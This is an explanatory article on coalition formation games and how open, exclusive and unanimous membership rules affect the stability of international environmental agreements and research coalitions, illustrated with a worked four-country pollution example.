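# Open, exclusive and unanimity membership rules in coalition formation games

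## How coalition games model international agreements

A coalition formation game is a mathematical model of how players, usually countries or firms, sort themselves into groups that act together. Economists use these games to study cartels, joint research and, above all, treaties on cross-border problems such as pollution. Such a treaty can leave every country better off than no treaty and still collapse, because each country may do even better by staying out and letting the others bear the cost. Which groups form and last depends on the gains at stake and on the membership rule, which determines who may enter a coalition and whose consent they need. Under open membership, any player may join a coalition without its members' consent. Under exclusive membership, a newcomer needs the consent of a majority or all of the current members. Under unanimous formation, a coalition forms only if every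 proposed member agrees.

### The two-stage game

The effect of a membership rule depends on what players stand to gain from each possible grouping, which most of the literature calculates with a two-stage game. Hagen, von Mouche and Weikard (2020) set out its general form in *The Two-Stage Game Approach to Coalition Formation*. In the first stage, all players simultaneously and independently choose a membership action, which can be as simple as signing or not signing a treaty. The membership rule converts these choices into a coalition structure, which divides all the players into separate groups, including groups of one. In the second stage, each group acts as a single player. Its members jointly choose how much to emit or produce to maximize the sum of their own payoffs, without considering the payoffs of outsiders.

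Four players can divide into groups in fifteen ways. If the players are identical, only the group sizes matter, which leaves five cases: {4}, {3,1}, {2,2}, {2,1,1} and {1,1,1,1}. {3,1} means one group of three and one player alone, and {4} is the grand coalition, which contains every player. An outsider is a player who is not in the coalition under discussion.

The analyst solves the game backwards, first working out what each group would do and what each player would get under every coalition structure. The analyst then uses these payoffs to look for first-stage membership choices that no player would want to change, given the others' choices.

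That last condition matters a lot when the players are states, because no authority stands above them. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, points out that an injured country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but the court cannot force the offender to appear or accept punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that it holds only while each member finds it in its own interest to belong. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) treats this as the essential feature of environmental treaties.

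Finus (2004) explains in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* that states can free-ride by staying out of a treaty or by joining it and breaking its terms. The two-stage game covers only staying out. It assumes that members comply, so it understates the difficulty of real cooperation, and any pessimistic results apply only to whether states join.

### An example with four countries

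Take four identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each chooses a level of restraint q, for instance the amount of emissions it forgoes. Every unit of restraint, whoever supplies it, is worth 1 to each of the four. The cost falls only on the country that supplies it and grows with the square of the effort. Writing Q for the total restraint of all four, a country's payoff is

Q − q²/2.

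Barrett's FAO report uses the same function with two extra constants, one for the size of the benefit and one for the size of the cost. Setting both to 1 changes only the units.

A country acting alone gains 1 from its next unit of restraint at a cost of q, so it stops at q = 1. A coalition of k countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each member's next unit is worth k to the group and each stops at q = k. A coalition of three therefore supplies nine units, three from each member. In {3,1} the outsider adds one unit, which makes Q = 10. Each member gets 10 − 9/2 = 5.5 and the outsider gets 10 − 1/2 = 9.5. Payoffs in the other cases can be calculated the same way.

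| Coalition structure | Total restraint Q | Payoff to each coalition member | Payoff to each country alone | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | 16 | 8 | none alone | 32 |
| {3,1} | 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 26 |
| {2,2} | 8 | 6 | none alone | 24 |
| {2,1,1} | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 19 |
| {1,1,1,1} | 4 | no coalition | 3.5 | 14 |

Full cooperation raises the sum of payoffs from 14 to 32. But the highest individual payoff in any arrangement is 9.5, which goes to the country outside the three-member coalition in {3,1}.

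This is a game with positive externalities, meaning outsiders gain when others form or enlarge a coalition. A country that stays alone gets 3.5 when the other three are also alone, 5.5 when two of them form a coalition and 9.5 when all three do. Price cartels have the same property, since firms outside the cartel enjoy the higher price. With negative externalities, outsiders lose when others combine, as when rival firms pool their technology and leave the rest behind. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) consider the sign of the externality crucial to whether coalitions succeed. In the literature they draw on, positive externalities encourage free-riding and small stable coalitions, while negative ones encourage large coalitions.

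The example makes cooperation look more effective than it does in many models, where outsiders respond to a coalition's cuts by polluting more and so offset part of them. Here, a country alone chooses q = 1 whatever the others do. Researchers disagree about whether real polluters behave like this. The economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, who brought coalition theory to treaties in 1993, could hardly think of a country that had raised its carbon dioxide emissions because others had cut theirs. Finus describes how this could happen without any government intending it. If treaty members burn less oil, the price of oil drops, and countries outside the treaty burn more.

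### Internal and external stability

A coalition is internally stable if no member does better by leaving. It is externally stable if no outsider who is allowed to join wants to. Economists call a coalition "stable" if it is both internally and externally stable.

The tests come from the study of cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) analysed an industry where one group of firms sets the price and the remaining firms take that price as given. The cartel's members hold back output to keep the price up. The outsiders sell at the same price without holding back, so they always earn more than the members do. A member may still lose by leaving, because its exit pushes the price down, and when firms are few the fall in price can cost it more than its extra sales bring in. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that with a finite number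 of identical firms some cartel size is always stable. Their proof starts with a cartel of one and keeps adding a firm as long as an outsider would gain by joining. This process stops at the latest when no outsiders remain. No member would then gain by leaving, because the last firm to enter gained by entering and all the firms are alike.

In the four-country example, the grand coalition fails the internal test. Each member of {4} gets 8. If one leaves and the other three stay together, the result is {3,1} and the leaver gets 9.5, a gain of 1.5. The three who remain respond by cutting their restraint from 4 to 3 each, and the leaver cuts its own from 4 to 1, so total restraint falls from 16 to 10. This reduces the leaver's benefit by 6, but its own cost of restraint falls by 7.5.

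The coalition of three is a borderline case because a member gets 5.5 in {3,1} and would also get 5.5 as an outsider in {2,1,1} if it left and the other two stayed together. Under the convention used here, an indifferent player stays put, so {3,1} is internally stable. This agrees with the definitions in d'Aspremont and colleagues, which count a cartel as stable when a move would leave the mover's payoff unchanged. {3,1} is also externally stable, because the outsider's payoff would fall from 9.5 to 8 if it joined.

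The same convention also makes a single pair stable. An outsider in {2,1,1} gets 5.5 whether it stays out or becomes the third member, so it stays out. Barrett's FAO report instead assumes that an indifferent country joins, which makes three the only stable size. The largest stable size is three under either assumption.

### Why the limit is three

The limit does not depend on there being four countries. Let there be n countries with the same payoff function, of which k form the only coalition while the rest act alone. Total restraint is k² + (n − k), and each member gets

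k²/2 + n − k.

If one member leaves and the other k − 1 stay together, the leaver gets

(k − 1)² + (n − k + 1) − 1/2.

Subtracting the member's payoff from the leaver's gives the gain from leaving:

(k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

The gain from leaving does not depend on n, the total number of countries. It is −0.5 for a member of a pair, zero in a coalition of three, 1.5 in a coalition of four, 4 in a coalition of five and 31.5 in a coalition of ten. No coalition of more than three countries is therefore internally stable, for any n.

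Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, split the decision to join into two steps, which makes the reason easier to see. Suppose the outsider in {3,1} considers joining. It first has to raise its own restraint from 1 to 3 to match the members. That adds 2 to its benefit and 4 to its costs, a net loss of 2. Then all four countries go from 3 to 4. This adds 4 to the newcomer's benefit and 3.5 to its costs, a net gain of 0.5. In this example, the net gain from the second step is 0.5 at every coalition size. The loss from the first step is (k − 2)²/2 for a country that becomes the k-th member, so it grows with the square of the increase needed to match the existing members. When joining would create a coalition of more than three members, the loss is always larger than the gain.

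A coalition of three achieves a smaller share of the gains from full cooperation as the number of countries grows. With four countries, it secures 12 of the 18 units that full cooperation would add to the sum of payoffs. Barrett's FAO report gives an example with ten countries, where the sum rises from 38,000 without a treaty to 57,200 with three signatories and would reach 200,000 under full cooperation, so the coalition secures about 12 percent of the possible gain. With a hundred countries, the same formulas give about 0.1 percent.

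Karp and Simon prove that the result of three members holds whenever benefits rise in proportion to total restraint and marginal cost, the cost of each further unit, rises at a steady or increasing rate. Without the condition on marginal cost, a stable coalition can be any size. In one of their special cases, each country can supply at most one unit of restraint, at a cost of 3.5, and each unit is again worth 1 to every country. Three countries acting together supply nothing, because a unit costs 3.5 and brings the three of them only 3. Four countries do act, and each member gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one of them leaves, the other three stop and the leaver gets nothing, so nobody leaves. Karp and Simon argue that marginal costs typically violate the condition when countries can choose among several technologies, which makes three a weaker guide to real treaties than its long use in the literature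 suggests.

Changing the assumptions about benefits can also produce large coalitions. Barrett found in 1994 that when each further unit of abatement is worth less than the one before, a stable treaty may include many countries or even all of them, depending on costs. But treaties with many members were stable only where full cooperation would have added little. Later writers call this the paradox of cooperation. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) reports that the large coalitions in Barrett's model require so much abatement that emissions would have to be negative, and that once later authors ruled this out, mostly small coalitions were left.

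### Who cooperates, and whether money helps

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, were among the first to apply the cartel tests to treaties. They compare the situation to the game of chicken, where each side hopes the other will give way but would rather give way itself than see both hold out. Earlier writers on shared resources had often described it as a prisoner's dilemma, where refusing to cooperate is best whatever the others do. In the example, a country's best choice depends on how many others cooperate. If just one other country is ready to sign, a country gets 4 by signing and 3.5 by refusing. If three others are ready, it gets 8 by signing and 9.5 by refusing. There is a real risk that every country waits for the rest and all end up at 3.5.

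The model also does not determine which countries will sign, since all countries in it are identical. Barrett suggests that differences between countries would help determine who signs in practice, as do Carraro and Siniscalco.

Members can pay outsiders to join, but these transfers increase the members' own incentive to leave. In {3,1}, the three members would each gain 2.5 if the fourth country joined, and the fourth would lose 1.5, so a little over 0.5 from each member would cover its loss. Each paying member would then have slightly less than 7.5, and could get 9.5 by leaving if the others stayed. The transfer therefore raises its gain from leaving from 1.5 to about 2. Carraro and Siniscalco prove more generally that, starting from a stable coalition, no transfer that the members can finance out of their own gains will enlarge it unless some countries can bind themselves to stay. In one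 linear-quadratic example, three committed countries could bring in four more, however many countries there were in total. But states without a common authority find it hard to make binding commitments.

### What the payoffs leave open

The limit of three assumes that there is a single coalition, which a country can only enter or leave, and that the remaining members stay together after an exit. Neither assumption is in the payoff table. Finus includes the number of coalitions, the openness of membership and the degree of consensus among the things a modeller must specify before the game can be solved. Carraro and Marchiori, in *Stable Coalitions*, examine how coalition size varies with such assumptions, and Finus and Rundshagen (2003), in *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, compare six sets of rules for the same treaty problem.

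The four-country example shows that the membership rules matter. A member of the trio in {3,1} would gain by leaving to join the lone country, because it would get 6 in {2,2} instead of 5.5. The lone country's payoff would drop from 9.5 to 6, so it will refuse if the rules allow it to. If anyone may join anyone, the move goes ahead and {3,1} breaks down. Whether a country gains by leaving the grand coalition depends on what the other three do next. The leaver gets 9.5 if they stay together but 3.5 if they split into single countries, in which case no member of {4} has a reason to leave.

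## Open membership, where anyone may join

Under open membership, nobody can turn a newcomer away. The consequences depend on how many agreements countries can form, and economists use the same name for two different games. In the single-agreement game, each country chooses whether to sign one treaty. In the several-coalition game, countries can form any number of separate treaties, each open to any country that wants to join.

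### One treaty or several

Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008), in *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory*, describe both games by what each country announces. In the single-agreement game, a country announces 0 or 1. Countries that announce 1 form the coalition, provided there are at least two of them, and the rest stay alone. If A, B and C announce 1 and D announces 0, the result is {3,1}. No combination of announcements produces {2,2}, because there is only one treaty to sign. A country that changes its announcement either leaves the coalition or joins it. Internal and external stability test exactly these two moves, so the limit of three is a result about this game.

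In the several-coalition game, each of the n countries announces one of n labels. Countries that announce the same label form a coalition, and a country that is the only one to announce its label stays alone. If A and B announce label 1 while C and D announce label 2, the coalition structure is {2,2}. If D announces label 3, it is {2,1,1}. Whenever two countries share a label, at least one label is unused, so a member can always leave its coalition and be alone. But it can also switch to a label that another country has announced. Finus and colleagues therefore add a further test, intercoalitional stability, which requires that no member of one coalition gains by switching to another.

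In both games, a country considering a change takes the other countries' announcements as fixed. If it leaves a coalition, the remaining members still share an address, so they stay together. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, list this among the standard assumptions of the single-agreement game, and it applies unchanged in the address game.

### The four countries with several coalitions

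The table applies the several-coalition game to the four-country example. For each coalition structure, it gives the best move available to any single country and that country's payoff before and after the move. The last column gives the result under the single-agreement game, assuming that indifferent countries stay put.

| Coalition structure | Best move for one country | Its payoff before and after | Result of the move | Stable with several coalitions? | Stable with a single agreement? |
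|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | A member leaves to be alone | 8 → 9.5 | {3,1} | No | No |
| {3,1} | A member joins the lone country | 5.5 → 6 | {2,2} | No | Yes |
| {2,2} | Every move loses | 6 → 5.5 | {2,1,1} or {3,1} | Yes | Cannot arise |
| {2,1,1} | One lone country joins the other | 5.5 → 6 | {2,2} | No | Yes |
| {1,1,1,1} | One lone country joins another | 3.5 → 4 | {2,1,1} | No | Yes |

Only {2,2} is stable in the several-coalition game. A member of a pair gets 6, but would get only 5.5 by going off alone or joining the other pair. Since either move would leave it strictly worse off, the result does not depend on what indifferent countries do. From any other structure, profitable moves by one country at a time lead to {2,2}. Starting from full cooperation, one country leaves, then one of the remaining three joins it, and the sum of payoffs falls from 32 to 26 to 24. Starting with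 everyone alone, two pairs form one after the other, and the sum rises from 14 to 19 to 24.

Only the step from {3,1} to {2,2} depends on open entry, because the lone country would refuse its new partner if it could. Once the pair has formed, that country has no better option than to stay, since leaving would give it 5.5.

This step is odd because the game treats a country that has signed nothing as a coalition of one that must admit newcomers, and a newcomer's arrival commits that country to doubling its own restraint from 1 to 2. A treaty can leave its accession clause open, but a lone country has no treaty for others to join. If lone countries could decline a partner while real coalitions stayed open, {3,1} would survive alongside {2,2}, because a member leaving the trio could only be alone and would again get 5.5. The collapse of {3,1} is therefore a weaker prediction about actual treaties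 than the table suggests.

The single-agreement game has the opposite weakness, because it allows too many outcomes. Finus (2008) points out in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* that it is always stable in this game for every country to stay alone. If all four countries announce 0, a country that switches to 1 has nobody to cooperate with, so nothing changes. A pair is also stable in the example if indifferent outsiders stay out. The sum of payoffs can therefore be 14, 19 or 26, while the several-coalition game always gives 24.

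Hagen and colleagues use a stricter test, semi-strict equilibrium, in which a member may be indifferent about leaving but an outsider must lose by joining. Only {3,1} passes. In {2,1,1} an outsider could join at no loss, and when all four announce 0, a country could switch to 1 at no loss. If countries can be expected to reach the semi-strict outcome, allowing several coalitions reduces the sum of payoffs from 26 to 24. If they might instead get stuck with nobody signing, allowing several coalitions could raise the sum by 10.

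### More places to defect to

Why does the trio hold together in one game and not in the other? Suppose a country leaves a coalition of a members and enters one that has c members once it has arrived, with c = 1 if it goes off alone. A coalition of k countries supplies k² units of restraint, so the move changes the total by

(a − 1)² − a² + c² − (c − 1)² = 2(c − a).

The country's own cost changes from a²/2 to c²/2. Its gain from moving is therefore 2(c − a) − (c² − a²)/2, which can be rewritten as

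[(a − 2)² − (c − 2)²]/2.

A country gains from a move that brings the size of its own group closer to two, so members of a pair never want to move. A trio and a lone country are both one away from two, which explains the tie at 5.5. In the single-agreement game, a member of a trio can only leave to be alone, but in the several-coalition game it can also form a pair with any country that is alone. Coalitions of four or more fail in both games because a member gains by leaving.

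A second treaty can also help, by giving countries that reject the first one something to join. Finus argued in 2004 that allowing several coalitions leads to more abatement and higher welfare overall, because some of the countries outside a single treaty would form their own. In the example, the two lone countries in {2,1,1} do this, and the sum of payoffs rises from 19 to 24. But the argument assumes that the first coalition stays intact. Finus and colleagues later wrote that countries with similar interests can make their own agreement, but also that a member who would have stayed if its only alternative was to quit may leave for a more attractive coalition.

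With four countries, starting from a trio, the second effect is larger, but this changes with six. The several-coalition game then has two stable structures, {3,3} with a total payoff of 81 and {2,2,2} with 60. Both totals are higher than the 57 from a single trio with three countries outside it, but lower than the 108 from full cooperation. The trios in {3,3} are stable because a member that wants a smaller group has no lone country to join.

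Carraro and Siniscalco report a similar pattern for identical countries whose choices do not depend on what others do. In one type of outcome, the countries form groups of three, with one or two left over if the total is not a multiple of three. With the payoffs used here and fully open entry, any leftover countries would make this outcome unstable, because a member of a trio would gain by joining one of them. Carraro and Siniscalco also find that the grand coalition is never an equilibrium in their model of climate negotiations when countries choose simultaneously which agreement to sign. They conclude that two or more agreements are probably a more sensible goal than a single global one, but call the extension of this result to countries that differ very preliminary.

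Research partnerships whose results leak out to other firms work in much the same way. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, found that when a lot leaks out, open membership leads to less concentrated coalition structures and less research across the industry than exclusive membership does. Full cooperation was rarely an equilibrium under either rule. Heumesser (2008), in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, uses Finus and Rundshagen's definition of concentration, under which one structure is more concentrated than another if it can be reached from the other by moving members one at a time into coalitions of equal or larger size. For example, {3,1} is more concentrated than {2,2}, and total restraint is 10 under {3,1} and 8 under {2,2}.

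The above applies when outsiders gain from a coalition. When identical rival firms form associations to cut their own costs, open membership instead brings every firm into one association. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) shows that this may not happen when the firms differ.

### Why most environmental treaties are open

Finus found in 2004 that almost all protocols of major environmental treaties let any country accede. The usual reasoning is that cleaner air or a stable climate benefits everyone, so members should welcome anyone who helps to pay for it. This holds in the example, where each existing member gains k − 1/2 when a lone country joins a coalition of k members.

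Broad membership also has practical advantages. With fewer countries outside the treaty, there is less opportunity for outsiders to pollute more in response to members' cuts, and members have more places to look for cheap reductions. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, industrialized countries gave developing countries many incentives to join, which Finus considers a clever strategy in retrospect. An open treaty is also easier to defend as legitimate. When pollution reaches every country, excluding some from the treaty can prompt the complaint that a few governments are deciding for the rest.

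Open membership does not by itself lead countries to join an agreement. The UN climate convention of 1992, which set no specific obligations to cut emissions, had 186 parties when Finus wrote, but only 38 countries originally accepted emission ceilings under the later Kyoto Protocol. This roughly matches the single-agreement game, in which outsiders are free to join but choose not to.

That game also more closely matches how states have organized their treaties. According to Finus, every agreement regulating a particular pollutant has been a single agreement, whereas models that allow several coalitions predict several regional ones. Either the models are wrong, he suggests, or institutions and politics have kept countries from forming separate agreements. He adds that the models and the record could be reconciled by regarding the 1994 Oslo Protocol on sulphur as several agreements in one,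 since it gave its members different obligations. The United States came closer to forming a separate agreement when, after withdrawing from Kyoto, it announced that it would cooperate on climate policy with countries that had similar interests.

Finus gives three reasons why members may be wary of a newcomer even when they gain directly from it. The most important is that the newcomer can make the coalition unstable. A newcomer takes on new costs, so it has reason to join only if the existing members also do more in return. Their heavier obligations then give them a stronger motive to leave. In the example, a fourth member would make the treaty universal and oblige the other three to raise their restraint from 3 to 4 each. They would be better off than before, but each would now gain by leaving, which was not true with three members.

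The fourth country does better outside, so it would need another motive to join, such as a payment or concern for its reputation. Finus also worries that a government that signs to look good may be less inclined to keep its promises, and that its failure sets a bad example for the other members. The two-stage game cannot represent this problem because it assumes that members comply.

Finus's remaining reason is that most environmental treaties can adopt new decisions only by unanimity, so every additional member is one more government that can block a stricter target in later negotiations. Members could deal with this by changing the voting rule while keeping membership open. The stability problem is harder to avoid, because it comes from the extra effort that makes a larger coalition worth having.

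Finus concludes that future environmental treaties might do well to let members decide whether to admit applicants, as clubs whose benefits go only to members typically do. Refusing a country entry would not stop it from free-riding, because it would still enjoy the cleaner air. The only reason to refuse is to keep the existing members together. In support of this reason, Finus and Rundshagen (2009) show in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* that, in general, agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive than under open membership. But a coalition that is easier to sustain may also be too small to achieve much.

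## Exclusive membership, where members may refuse newcomers

Under exclusive membership, a coalition's current members control who enters but not who leaves. Economists model the rule either by having countries submit lists of the partners they want or by having members vote on each applicant. Which coalitions last can depend on which of these models is used.

### Partner lists and admission votes

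In the list version, each country names itself and the other countries with which it is willing to form a coalition. Countries with exactly the same list form a coalition. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz proposed this game in 1983, and it became known as the delta model. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, gives an example with three players. A and B each list A, B and C, while C lists only B and C. A and B then form a coalition and C is left alone, so a coalition can be smaller than the list its members submitted.

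Members can refuse newcomers because every country must include itself on its own list. If A and B each list only A and B, C cannot submit the same list, so it stays out until both add it to theirs. Consent can also be one-sided. In Heumesser's four-country example, the third country lists only itself, while the fourth lists the third and itself. The third can join the fourth by changing its list, but the fourth cannot join the third by changing its own.

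Any member can leave. If one member of a trio switches to a list with only its own name, the other two still have matching lists and stay together. This assumption, continuation after exit, also applies under open membership. In Hart and Kurz's gamma model, the whole coalition breaks up when one member leaves.

In the vote version, a country applies to a coalition and the current members accept or refuse it by majority or unanimous vote. A lone country decides whether to accept a partner. Finus and Rundshagen compare four exclusive games that differ in the degree of unanimity they require. If countries are identical, the voting threshold makes no difference, because a newcomer affects all members of a coalition equally and they vote alike. If countries differ, a newcomer that benefits two members of a three-country coalition and harms the third can join under majority voting but not under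 unanimity.

The two versions differ most when everyone would welcome a newcomer. Suppose two lone countries would both gain by pairing up, but each has listed only itself. Neither can create the pair by changing its own list, because the other's list would not match. In the vote version, one can apply and the other will accept. The list version can therefore leave countries stuck in arrangements that a single accepted application would end.

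### Refusal adds stable outcomes and removes none

If a coalition structure is stable when countries can form several coalitions and anyone may join any of them, it remains stable when members may refuse newcomers. Stability under open membership means that no country gains by leaving to be on its own or by moving into another group. Letting members refuse newcomers doesn't change payoffs or stop countries from leaving. It only blocks some moves into other groups, so a country that had no profitable move before still has none.

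Similarly, any newcomer that can win unanimous consent can also win a majority, so every structure that is stable under majority admission is also stable under unanimous admission.

For the list version, Yi and Hyukseung Shin proved in 2000 that a structure is stable exactly when no member of any coalition would gain by leaving to be alone. The proof is that if each country lists precisely the members of its own group, no outsider can match that list, so a single country can only leave. Nobody can stop a country that would gain by leaving, because it can always list only itself.

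The list version always has at least one stable structure, the one in which every country is alone, because nobody has a coalition to leave. Open membership sometimes has none when there are five or more players. Heumesser describes a five-country case, with different payoffs from those used here, in which some country always gains by moving, so the structure cycles through {3,2}, {3,1,1} and {2,2,1}.

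This guarantee is worth little in practice, since the structure that always survives is the one with no cooperation at all. The larger stable set can consist mostly of poor outcomes. Carraro (1998), in *Beyond Kyoto*, tabulates payoffs for six countries that match the example used here, except that they are measured from what each country gets when all are alone. On the original scale, the list version keeps the two structures that are stable under open membership, {3,3} with a total of 81 and {2,2,2} with 60, and adds five more:

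- {3,2,1}, with a total of 66
- {3,1,1,1}, with 57
- {2,2,1,1}, with 51
- {2,1,1,1,1}, with 42
- all six countries alone, with 33

None of the five does better than {3,3}, and four of them do worse than {2,2,2}. With six countries, letting members refuse newcomers cannot improve on the best outcome under open membership, but it can lead to a much worse one.

### The trio survives with four countries

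With four countries, letting members refuse newcomers does add a better outcome. The table compares open membership, where countries may form several coalitions, with the vote version and two forms of the list version. In the first form, only one country at a time can change its list. In the second, any group of countries can change their lists together if they all gain, which is the test Hart and Kurz used. Indifferent countries do not switch.

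| Coalition structure | Sum of payoffs | Stable under open membership? | Stable with admission votes? | Stable with lists, one country moving? | Stable with lists, groups moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | 32 | No | No | No | No |
| {3,1} | 26 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {2,2} | 24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| {2,1,1} | 19 | No | No | Yes | No |
| {1,1,1,1} | 14 | No | No | Yes | No |

Under open membership, {3,1} collapses because a member of the trio joins the lone country. Under any exclusive rule, the lone country refuses the defector because accepting would cut its own payoff from 9.5 to 6. This right to refuse keeps the trio together. The trio's own right to refuse newcomers has no effect, because the lone country does not want to join.

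The total payoff rises from 24 under {2,2} to 26 under {3,1}, but each of the trio's three members gets half a unit less, while the outsider gets 3.5 more. A country that did not know which role it would have could still prefer {3,1}, because the average payoff is 6.5 instead of 6. The result depends on the convention that indifferent members stay, since a trio member that left to be alone would still get 5.5. Without that convention, {3,1} would break down under every rule.

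Admission votes rule out the two weakest structures, {1,1,1,1} and {2,1,1}, because any two lone countries gain by forming a pair and so accept each other. This leaves {3,1} and {2,2}, and where countries end up depends on where they start. If all four cooperate at first, one leaves and the process stops at {3,1}. If all start alone, they end up in {2,2}, as they do under open membership. The right to refuse therefore helps here when a large agreement is shrinking, but not when countries start alone.

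Hart and Kurz's stricter test leaves only {3,1}. It rejects {2,2} because all four countries could change their lists at once to form {4}, where each would get 8 instead of 6. But {4} would not last, since a member could then leave for 9.5. *Advances in Negotiation Theory* (Carraro 2005), a review of these games, warns that such stringent tests can produce unrealistic predictions. Yi and Shin use a milder test, coalition-proofness, which ignores any joint move that some of the movers would undo. In the list version, it keeps {3,1} and {2,2} and rejects the two weaker structures, the same result as with admission votes.

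In this example, exclusive membership improves on the best open outcome only when the number of countries is one more than a multiple of three. The best stable structure under exclusive membership has as many trios as possible, with any leftover countries grouped together. If two are left over, they form a pair, and a trio member gains nothing by becoming its third member. If one is left over, trio members want to join it, and only a refusal stops them. With seven countries, the best stable structure is {3,3,1} with refusal, for a total of 105.5, and {3,2,2} without it, for a total of 97.5. Full cooperation would give 171.5.

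### Whom members would turn away

The payoffs also show when a coalition would use its right to refuse. As before, a country that leaves a coalition of a members and becomes the c-th member of another changes total restraint by 2(c − a). Each country already in the receiving coalition raises its own restraint from c − 1 to c, which costs it c − 1/2. Its gain from accepting the newcomer is therefore

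2(c − a) − (c − 1/2) = c − 2a + 1/2.

Members accept a newcomer if its current group, of size a, is at most half of c, the size their own group would become. Otherwise they would lose by admitting it, so they refuse. The newcomer's current group matters because the remaining members cut their restraint when it leaves. In the step from {3,1} to {2,2}, a is 3 and c is 2, so the lone country would lose 3.5 by admitting the newcomer.

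An applicant that was previously alone does not leave another coalition, so each of the k existing members gains k − 1/2, as before. If there is only one coalition, every applicant was previously alone, so members never refuse anyone, and exclusive and open membership give the same result. In the 1998 model, Carraro assumes that each member's payoff rises with the size of the coalition, and notes that members therefore never refuse a country that wants to join.

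Exit limits the size of a single treaty, and members cannot prevent exit by controlling entry. A member of {4} gets 8 inside and 9.5 outside, so it gains 1.5 by leaving, even if the others threaten never to readmit it. There is therefore no reason to expect a restrictive accession clause to increase membership in a single treaty whose benefits reach everyone. In such cases, exclusive membership matters only if countries could move between several groups.

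### Research coalitions with high spillovers

Yi and Shin studied several groups at once, using firms that invest in research instead of countries that cut pollution. The firms are identical, and research lowers their production costs. Each firm's profit depends on its own investment and the industry's total investment, and it rises when other firms invest more, because their results leak out. In Heumesser's account of the model, results reach partners and outsiders at the same rate, so joining a research coalition gives a firm no privileged access to knowledge. But partners choose their investments to maximize their joint profit, so each considers how its research helps the others. Members of large coalitions therefore invest more than members of small ones.

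The results rest on three properties of the firms' profits:

- Firms that are not involved in a change gain when the coalition structure becomes more concentrated.
- Within any structure, members of a smaller coalition earn more than members of a larger one.
- If a member leaves its coalition for another that is at least as large, the partners it leaves behind earn more.

The four-country example has all three properties. In {2,2}, a country's payoff rises from 6 to 9.5 when its partner joins the other pair. This also explains why small coalitions refuse newcomers from large ones. If they accepted, they would lose the advantage of being small while others contribute most of the effort.

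Suppose there is a largest coalition size at which members would not gain by leaving to be alone, and that members of any larger coalition would gain by doing so, whatever the structure. Yi and Shin showed that the most concentrated stable structure under exclusive membership then has as many coalitions of that size as possible, with the remaining firms together in one smaller coalition. Suppose also that whenever the largest coalition has at least two more members than the smallest, a member of the largest gains by joining some smaller one. Under open membership, the smaller coalition cannot refuse that member, so coalition sizes in a stable structure differ by at most one.

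When there are six firms and research results leak out completely, nine of the eleven possible structures are stable under exclusive membership. The exceptions are a coalition of all six and a coalition of five with one firm outside. The most concentrated of the nine is {4,2}, which is stable because the firms in the pair refuse to let a member of the four join them. Under open membership a member of the four could join the pair and would, so the most concentrated stable structure is {3,3}. Total investment rises with concentration, so the industry does more research under {4,2} than under {3,3}.

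This comparison is between the most concentrated stable structures, but exclusive membership also allows all the less concentrated ones, down to every firm working alone. Yi and Shin strengthened the comparison by considering only coalition-proof structures. Under the conditions above, the coalition-proof structure under open membership is never more concentrated than any coalition-proof structure under exclusive membership, though the two may be the same.

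Under either rule, firms in larger industries fall well short of full cooperation. Yi and Shin calculated outcomes for up to nine firms, with 60, 80 or 100 percent of research results leaking out. With five or more firms, a single coalition of all of them was never stable, although it would have produced the highest total payoff. More leakage did make more concentrated structures stable under both rules. Because free-riding remained the main obstacle, Yi suggested that governments subsidize research consortia to encourage more firms to join, at least for basic research, where spillovers are high.

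Greenhouse gas cuts, like this kind of research, benefit outsiders who don't contribute. In a simulated climate treaty, Eyckmans and Finus (2003) also found that exclusive membership with unanimous decisions led to better outcomes than open membership.

### Other assumptions that change coalition size

The membership rule is one of six features that Carraro and Marchiori vary in *Stable Coalitions*, which appeared as a discussion paper in 2002 and a book chapter in 2003. The others are:

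- whether countries decide at the same time or one after another
- whether successive turns run in a line or a circle
- what each country expects the others to do in response to its own decision
- whether a member's payoff always rises with the size of the coalition
- whether outsiders change their emissions when members cut theirs

Carraro and Marchiori find that the size of the stable coalition depends heavily on which features are combined, and ranges from a few signatories to full cooperation. Carraro's other work and the four-country example show how several of these features interact with members' right to refuse newcomers.

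Members would not want to refuse a country that was previously alone if each member's payoff keeps rising as the coalition grows. If the payoff instead peaks at some size and then falls, as when members cooperate on technology that gives them an advantage over outside competitors, they have a reason to stop admitting countries before everyone has joined. Carraro warns that countries that differ from one another may also disagree about whom to exclude. One country may want two particular partners who would both prefer someone else, and a vote on membership may then fail to settle on any group, even though at least one stable coalition exists.

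Cooperation can fail altogether when outsiders respond to members' cuts by emitting more, which economists call carbon leakage. Carraro's 1998 paper gives a six-country case with a single treaty and strong leakage. With payoffs multiplied by 1,000, each country gets 20.4 when there is no treaty. Members get less than that in a pair (13.9), a trio (13.3) or a group of four (15.6). Each member gets 22.2 in a group of five and 41.7 in a group of six, but a country that leaves the group of six gets 111.1. No coalition is stable. A pair would refuse a third member, since admitting one would lower each member's payoff from 13.9 to 13.3, but the pair would not form in the first place.

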